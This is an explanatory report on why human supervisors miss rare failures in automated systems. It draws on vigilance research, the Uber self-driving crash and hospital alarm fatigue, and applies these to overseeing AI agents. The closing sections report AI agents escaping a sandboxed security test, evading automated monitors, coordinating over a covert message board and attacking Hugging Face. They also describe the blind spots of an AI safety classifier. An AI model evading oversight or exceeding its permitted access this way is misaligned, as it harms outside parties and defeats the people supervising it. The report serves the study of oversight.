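Dealing with routine faults all day may do little to help a supervisor notice a kind of problem they have never seen, even though it seems like plenty of practice at noticing problems. However, the evidence comes from people playing a game, who had much less reason to search carefully than someone guarding against real harm.

### Hasty responses and the replies

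In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses happened because people answered too soon. After long runs of pictures without a target, people had got used to pressing the "absent" key quickly, and they had often already pressed it when they recognised the target. When the researchers let them correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of high miss rates.

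Hasty responses explain some results. In one very simple search, the effect of rarity appeared when people chose between two keys but not when they chose between four, presumably because having four made it harder to press one out of habit. But haste does not seem to be the whole explanation, because slowing people down did not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided the search into smaller parts, which did not help either.

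Eye-tracking studies also show that people often never look directly at the rare targets they miss. When they do, they are more likely to dismiss the target than if such targets were common. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect also occurs in moving displays, where giving up early does not explain it. So Fleck and Mitroff identified one cause among several, and its importance depends on the task.

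Catching a rare event also depends on noticing it while a correction can still take effect. A person who reviews payments the night before they go out has time to change their mind, but a supervisor on the loop may realise that something was wrong a second too late to stop it.

Some misses seem largely random. People looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of the Ts, even though they are clearly visible. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that missing a target once is a poor predictor of whether the same person will miss it in the same picture next time. If the errors were independent, a second look would reduce a 10% miss rate to 1%. The disappointing results for pairs of searchers suggest that rarity may affect both looks in the same way.

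### Depleted resources or too little to do

Psychologists disagree about why attention fails during a watch. On the older view, watching is dull and undemanding, so people become less alert. Grier (2003) describes a challenge to this view. People who do vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. According to the resource theory, watching uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. The theory fits Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity fell when people had to compare sounds played in quick succession with a remembered standard.

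The workload scores do not settle the question, because resisting boredom may also feel like hard work. The effect of short interruptions seems to support the older view. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. Neither these interruptions nor Mackworth's telephone call gave people much chance to recover from exhaustion, but they could bring a wandering mind back to the task.

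Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) linked mind-wandering to the low-prevalence effect in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else.

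People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. In displays that contained a target, the group that rarely saw targets also reported more mind-wandering. For these displays, the best-fitting statistical model predicted accuracy from mind-wandering alone, and including how rare the targets were added little.

Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind-wandering explains the whole effect, because their best model was often only slightly better than the others and the claim would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier work. They also suspect that their questions brought people's attention back to the task, so mind-wandering may matter more than they found. But they measured mind-wandering by asking people and did not control it. People who suspected they had made a mistake may have been more likely to report mind-wandering, although the researchers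 gave no feedback on accuracy.

Neither account predicts what happens when displays become more complex. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people monitoring three displays at once got worse almost from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Performance also stayed stable for the whole watch after several hundred practice trials had made a task automatic.

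Another explanation, which requires neither exhaustion nor boredom, is that new observers may expect more signals than they get and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that each explanation contains some truth and that several often operate together, which seems right given how much results differ between tasks.

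Both too much and too little work could affect people who oversee AI. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth contrasts the strain of checking large amounts of AI output with the passivity of approving work that is nearly always right. He warns that one person may experience both on the same day. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, which found that those who did a great deal of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. This finding relies on self-reports, and more fatigue does not necessarily mean more missed errors.

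### Real monitoring work

The best field evidence concerns how rarity affects detection. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They spread these over nine months so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session.

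This comparison is more convincing than a laboratory search for tools because it used experts and showed them the same images in both settings. However, the settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, a suspicious reading has consequences for a real patient, and radiologists have other work to do. These pressures may explain some of the difference.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in US airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when these were rare. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University simulated surveillance with several cameras, a job much closer to supervising a machine. People missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and 25% when there were 25, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a news report. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such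 as someone brandishing a knife, which suggests lapses of attention more than a strict criterion.

Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rare lesions were no more likely to be missed than common ones, even by novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind. Rarity may therefore matter little when the signal is easy to see. The size of the effect in one job does not reliably predict its size in another, and planted test events, discussed below, are one way to measure it in a particular job.

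There is less evidence from real work that detection declines over the course of a watch. The wartime radar patrols are a clear example, but they involved faint, brief signals on a single screen. In many control rooms, a reading that has drifted out of range usually stays there, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible until someone responds. Operators also talk, move about and do other jobs, which may help by interrupting the watch, much as Mackworth's telephone call did.

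Laboratory methods make the results harder to generalise. Researchers need enough false alarms to calculate d′ reliably, so some design tasks that produce more of them or ask for a confidence rating after every event. *The vigilance decrement* acknowledges that such methods improve measurement but make experiments less like the work that prompted them. Someone who must rate their confidence every few seconds is also more active than a supervisor with nothing to do.

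The supervisor of an AI agent is somewhere between these cases. A scrolling log resembles the radar screen, because each line is visible only briefly unless the supervisor stops to read it. A list of completed actions resembles the mammogram because it stays in view, though perhaps not long enough for the supervisor to prevent harm. Direct tests are needed to find out whether detection declines during a coding session, a question discussed below with the supervision of agents.

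## Complacency: how trust in a reliable system reduces checking

People in most vigilance experiments had little to do but watch one thing. Supervisors usually have other work, so they must decide how often to leave it and check the machine. If the machine has worked well for months, they may check it too rarely, which is called automation complacency. A complacent supervisor may be alert and able to recognise a problem, but is attending to something else when it appears.

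### The 1993 flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this effect. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They managed the fuel and did a tracking task (keeping a moving marker on target) by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which people were supposed to catch.

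The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people, reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability.

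Both groups had the same manual tasks and spent the same time at the controls, so neither a heavy workload nor tiredness alone can explain the difference. More likely, people learn what to expect from a machine that always performs the same way and look at it less, but have to keep watching one whose performance changes.

In a further test where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant. They therefore had the sensitivity, in signal detection terms, to detect the failures, but when they had three tasks to attend to, they were often not looking.

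The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and some people in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor. It therefore shows the danger of a machine that performs predictably, which is slightly different from one that performs well. In practice the two often go together, since a machine that works properly for months is both predictable and reliable.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. This makes sense if most practice consists of watching the machine get things right.

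### Why other work matters

Complacency and the vigilance decrement have different causes. Detection declined in Mackworth's clock test even though people had nothing else to do, but in the 1993 simulation detection was poor only when other tasks competed for people's attention.

The same measure can therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. A telephone call helped in the clock test, but it gives a supervisor who is already neglecting the machine another reason to look away. Taking away a supervisor's other work should reduce complacency, but over a long shift it could recreate the conditions of the clock test. The half-hour sessions in the simulation were too short to show how people would cope with a whole day of only monitoring.

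People whose only assigned task is monitoring may also find something else to do. Researchers can prevent this in a laboratory, but an employer cannot be sure that a supervisor will do nothing but monitor.

### The case for checking seldom

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a supervisor can miss failures even when dividing attention sensibly. Checking one thing takes attention away from another, so if a machine rarely fails, it may be best to check it only occasionally. Some failures will then happen between checks. If the accountant from the earlier examples checks the agent's payments on the hour, they will miss a wrong payment when it goes out at ten past, though hourly checks may be a sensible way to divide the day.

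A missed failure does not prove that a supervisor was complacent. The word implies that the supervisor did something wrong, so researchers would have to show that the supervisor checked less often than an optimal schedule requires. They would need a record of when the supervisor looked and an estimate of the best schedule, which depends on how often failures occur, how long each stays visible, how much harm a miss causes and how much effort a look takes. Detection rates alone are not enough, because a supervisor who follows the best schedule can still miss a failure, and one who rarely looks may be lucky and miss none.

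*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It applied a model that assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention to data from earlier research. The best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less in that simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, which might suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as trust grows. The paper concluded that complacency did not account for their poor detection.

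This is one model of one simulation, and its conclusion depends on the penalties it assigns. It does show that the question can be answered. It also weakens the usual reading of the 1993 experiment, which showed that people missed more failures but not that they looked less often than they should have.

### The arithmetic of looking

Simple arithmetic shows what a schedule of checks can achieve. Suppose a supervisor glances at a display at regular intervals, and an event begins at a random moment and stays visible for a fixed time. If the event lasts at least as long as the interval, a glance is certain to fall within it. If it is shorter, then

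P(a glance falls within the event) = time the event is visible / time between glances

An event that is visible for 6 seconds, with one glance every 30 seconds, gives 6/30, or 20%. The table shows other combinations.

| Event stays visible for | Glance every 5 seconds | Glance every 30 seconds | Glance every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 100% | 20% |
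| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance of catching the event, because they assume that the supervisor recognises it at a glance and responds instantly. If the supervisor needs 2 seconds to respond, they must notice the event in the first 4 of the 6 seconds, and the chance falls from 20% to 13%.

A checking schedule that works perfectly for slow faults can fail badly for fast ones. Suppose faults in a plant usually develop over ten minutes, as when a tank slowly overheats. An operator who glances at the display every 30 seconds will see each fault about 20 times before it does any harm, and could reasonably decide to look less often. Operators also tend to look more at a reading that is moving towards its limit, which helps them catch gradual changes. An operator with both habits will still probably miss a fault that appears suddenly and causes harm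 6 seconds later, and years of catching slow faults will not have revealed this weakness.

Whether to guard against the fast fault depends on how much other work would be lost. Suppose the fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and each glance takes a second away from other work. To be sure of seeing it, the operator must glance every 6 seconds, or 600 times an hour. Over 1,000 hours that is 600,000 glances, or about 167 hours of lost work for each fault. Losing that much work is reasonable if it saves a life but absurd if it only avoids an afternoon's delay. Glancing half as often doesn't improve the ratio, because the operator then sees half as many faults and still loses about 167 hours for each one found.

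If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, finding each fault takes about 1,670 hours of checking, or most of a working year. Saving a life still justifies that time, so the operator should keep glancing every 6 seconds. This may be roughly why the best schedule in the flight simulation could stay the same at different levels of reliability. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strongest when failures do little harm or develop slowly. When a failure can kill someone within seconds, a good record does little to justify checking less often.

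However, hardly anyone could do other useful work while glancing at a display every 6 seconds. The supervisor would in effect be watching full time and would face the problems of vigilance. If the harm follows within seconds, the best schedule may be one that people cannot keep up, in which case whoever designed the job is partly at fault.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. The job of the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport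 accidents.

Vasquez knew the test route well, having completed it 73 times with the software driving. That night, a camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the streaming company's records, her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

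The length of each glance matters more than the total time spent looking away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. A driver who looked away for one second in every three would also have been looking away about a third of the time, but would still have seen her in time. Looking away for 5 seconds at a stretch can make a driver miss that whole period, as happened in this crash.

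| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
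| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

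The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the strongest braking that the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it would not brake hard merely to soften the impact. In such an emergency, a timely response depended on the operator having already seen the danger.

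An alert when the software first detected Herzberg might have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, hard braking within 3.5 seconds of that detection would have stopped the car before it reached her. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez had taken control 3 seconds after the software warned her that it was disengaging, and an equally quick response to an alert about Herzberg would have been just fast enough. But the software had not identified a hazard when it first detected Herzberg, and an alert for every object it could not classify would soon have become unbearable.

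### Whether this was complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, she clearly checked too seldom. A hazard on a city street may leave only a few seconds to respond, and missing one can kill someone. She was watching a television show, which had no value for the job, so no sensible trade-off would justify looking away for 26.5 seconds. Uber's rules required her to monitor the road and keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

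The recordings show that she checked too seldom, but they don't show why. She may have looked away because the car had been reliable, which is plausible given her 73 earlier trips and the roughly 50,000 times Uber's fleet had driven the route. But nobody knows how she would have behaved in a car that made more mistakes, and some people use their phones while driving ordinary cars. Boredom could also have played a part.

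The NTSB went further and wrote that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The 1993 experiment doesn't support such a general claim, because people who had no other task detected failures very efficiently. Vasquez's official duties were nearly that simple. Besides monitoring, she only had to note unusual events on a tablet, which needed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. But she gave herself a second task by turning on the show. Good monitoring in a half-hour experiment therefore gives an employer only limited assurance about staff who work long shifts alone.

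### Individual and organisational causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. Its investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system. She had also broken a rule that Uber taught in the first week of training and enforced by dismissal or retraining. These are reasons to treat her conduct as a cause in its own right.

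Uber had also switched off the safety features built into the car, a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and because the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, which avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing nine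 months after the crash.

A second operator might also have prevented the death. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB regards the second operator as an extra pair of eyes and as someone who reminds the first operator of their responsibilities. The reminder may have mattered more, because a colleague busy with a laptop might have missed Herzberg but would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing on the console.

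Uber's supervisors had cameras inside the cars but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore had evidence of phone use while it was removing the second operator from its cars. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division had no dedicated safety manager at the time.

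The NTSB's list of contributing factors included poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while she had drugs in her system that can impair judgment.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. The Volvo's own automatic braking probably would have too, even with Vasquez watching her show. Uber could have kept that braking working in every car, whereas replacing Vasquez would have removed only one inattentive operator. The 18 earlier cases suggest that another operator would eventually have been looking at a phone at the wrong moment.

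### Responsibility in court

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. The criminal case against Vasquez focused on her conduct. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. Scripps News reported that the charge carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison.

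The case did not go to trial. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 under an agreement with prosecutors (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which could be reduced to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

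The plea and the settlement both avoided a trial, so neither produced a detailed ruling on how much an employer may expect of someone in Vasquez's position. The law journal post raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. The NTSB's figures suggest that an instant response was unnecessary, since an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds. It is less clear how many people would still be attentive when alone at night after more than 70 trips around the same route.

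## Alerts: what they add and why people dismiss them

An alert can reach a supervisor who is bored, busy with other work or looking at a phone, so it could make up for much of the poor monitoring described above. But Uber's engineers held back their car's braking because they feared false alarms, which are a problem for anyone who designs an alert for rare events.

### The base-rate problem

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending collision. Engineers had already developed alarms that detected most dangers and seldom reacted to harmless situations. But harmless situations are so much more common than collisions that a device reacting to even a tiny percentage of the harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Experience with other technologies had shown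 that drivers dislike false warnings.

The share of alerts that point to a real critical event is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, h is the alert's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The formula divides the real dangers the alert flags by everything it flags.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) provides figures that show how this works for an AI agent. It describes a classifier, a second AI model that stands in for a human approver and checks the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent, before they take effect. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 40 harmless actions, so its positive predictive value would be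 about 17%. (This matches the miss rate only by coincidence.) The table applies the same error rates to other assumed base rates.

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but its flags go from nearly always right in the first row to nearly always wrong in the last. The number of false alarms barely changes, because most actions are harmless in all four rows.

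An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be very informative. In the third row, one action in 1,000 is dangerous overall, compared with about one in six of those flagged. Someone who examined only the 48 flagged actions would find 8 of the 10 dangerous ones without reading the other 9,952. But someone who has other work to do, and finds that five out of six alerts are harmless, may stop examining them properly.

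Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs on the side of blocking, so it flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and lets most of them through. With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the first stage alone would catch about 9 and flag about 850 harmless actions. Adding the second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms but misses about one more dangerous action. That trade-off is good for most programming work, but perhaps not if the missed action could be catastrophic.

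The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but misses on only 52 real dangerous ones, so 17% means about nine misses. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic selected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone later identified it as a problem. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%, which suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger.

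Anthropic avoids some of the base-rate problem by keeping most alerts away from people. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. Claude Code stops and calls the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. These calls would nearly always deserve attention if false alarms were independent, because three in a row would almost never occur. But an agent that keeps trying similar actions may well trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, and a session with 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false alarms by chance.

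This arrangement saves the user's attention for cases that probably need it, but the user gets no alert about dangerous actions the classifier misses. Whether human testers would catch more is discussed below, with the supervision of agents.

### Compliance and reliance

A warning system affects supervisors even when it is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when none does. The accountant from the earlier examples complies by checking a payment that the software has flagged, and relies on the software by doing other work while it flags nothing.

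Supervisors should base compliance on how often alerts are right and reliance on how often silence is right. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, fewer than 2 of the 9,952 unflagged actions are dangerous. A supervisor could reasonably rely on silence there, but this is partly because dangerous actions are so rare. Even without the classifier, someone who assumed that every action was harmless would be right 99.9% of the time.

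In theory, then, false alarms should damage compliance and misses should damage reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 half-minute trials.

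The students were split into four groups. One group had no help with the gauge, and another had an automated aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
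|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

False alarms damaged compliance. Students whose aid gave many false alarms eventually agreed with 93% of its correct alerts, but they responded so slowly that they had probably checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not damage compliance. When the aid that missed most failures did announce one, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

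As expected, misses made students rely less on the aid. Students who knew their aid missed failures kept checking the gauge, and their joystick work suffered. More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet they did worse with the joystick during these silent periods than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so frequent false alarms could convince them that the whole system is unreliable.

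Designers often accept extra false alarms because a miss seems more dangerous. In this experiment, however, students detected failures better with no aid than with one that gave many false alarms. The aid was unusually bad, giving a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, compared with 0.4% of harmless actions for Anthropic's classifier. Each group also had only about eight students. Still, 40 of the aid's 72 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 56%, which few alerts for very rare events reach. People may therefore lose trust in an alert that is right more than half the time if it interrupts them every minute or so.

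People also obey alerts they should ignore. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), found that people used a warning system's information poorly whether or not it was valid. They had particular difficulty ignoring invalid warnings that were integrated with the other information they were using. The Patriot crews were in a similar situation, since their screens showed the false classification as part of the picture they relied on.

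### Alarm fatigue in a children's hospital

Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that required no action. Hospital staff often report it, but *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) noted that there was little empirical evidence of it in hospitals.

Christopher Bonafide and others then filmed nurses on a ward at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to see how quickly they responded to bedside monitors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that the team recorded 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, more than 20 an hour, but only 50 of them (0.4%) required action, or about one every 11 hours. The statistically adjusted median response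 time was 10.4 minutes.

HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the alarms were valid, so faulty equipment was not the main problem. The monitors were presumably reporting real readings that did not call for treatment. Different alarm limits might have helped, but more accurate sensors would have made little difference.

The nurses responded to some urgent alarms much faster than the ten-minute delay suggests. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal arrhythmia, a heart rhythm that can quickly kill. HealthDay reports an average of about a minute for the 50 critical alarms, although this may be the arrhythmia figure described differently. The nurses seem to have been sorting alarms by likely importance, much as Moray and Inagaki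 would recommend. If every visit had lasted a minute, answering each alarm immediately would have taken a third of every hour.

Nurses can prioritize alarms only as well as the information in them allows. A nurse who hears an arrhythmia alarm knows to hurry, but a deteriorating child may instead trigger a kind of alarm that has been harmless hundreds of times, and could then wait a long time for a response.

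Some results point to fatigue in particular. HealthExec reports that response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest to respond, as were those who had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to unimportant alarms might matter more than a burst of them on one day. This is plausible, but they observed normal work and did not control how many alarms each nurse heard. Experienced nurses may also be slower because they are better at judging which alarms can wait.

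### What alerts cannot recognise

Supervisors who act on every alert can still miss events, because an alert can flag only what its designers anticipated or what its model can recognise. A trained model covers more situations than a list of rules, but it has its own weaknesses.

When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which does not clearly permit it to overwrite the history of the shared code. Human judgment is especially valuable for such questions of authorisation, but in these cases no alert reaches a human. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no solution that did more good than harm.

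The information available to an alert also limits it. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's searches and commands, because these may contain hostile instructions. If the agent wants to cancel a particular job, then, the classifier cannot always tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. This seems a reasonable trade-off, but supervisors who rely on the alert need to know where it is weak, because otherwise those are the cases in which they will relax most.

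Unlike a patient's heart, an AI agent can change its behaviour in response to monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, studied agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Automated alerts may therefore miss deliberate evasion that a person watching the agents would notice.

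### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test in a research environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. While trying to complete the test, agents got out of this environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been using an internal software service as a message board.

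The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 makes it possible to compare the warnings with what people did about them.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using the message board and agents gaining forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
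| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the internal service | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuild it |
| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | None reported inside OpenAI during the intrusion | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
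| 19 July | The monitoring tool reports unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Part of OpenAI noticed the problem in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. The Next Web writes that OpenAI knew then that its models were reaching the internet, but OpenAI attributes the observation only to an internal team. OpenAI does not say whether that team had the authority to stop the work or told anyone who did, so the people who could have stopped it may not have known.

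Stopping then might have done more good than stopping later, because OpenAI's internal research model, which was responsible for most of the intrusion, was partly trained while the message board and internet access were available. In July, agents based on this model set up a new message board after OpenAI had disabled the old one. Intervening earlier could have prevented some of that learning, though OpenAI also found that agents sometimes improvised ways of communicating in other training.

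### The decision to let the run continue

On 27 June, people noticed the alert, investigated it and worked out much of what was happening. They knew that agents in a security test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the wider network. They had a chance to stop the run, but on-call staff advised that this was not required. People noticed the problem but failed to act on it effectively, probably because they did not fully understand it.

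OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, during which a tool that looks for attacks will flag many legitimate actions. Staff who learn that an alert came from the test may then consider it explained. This would be an unusual base-rate problem, because knowing about the test made the alert look harmless but was also a reason to worry about what else the agents might do.

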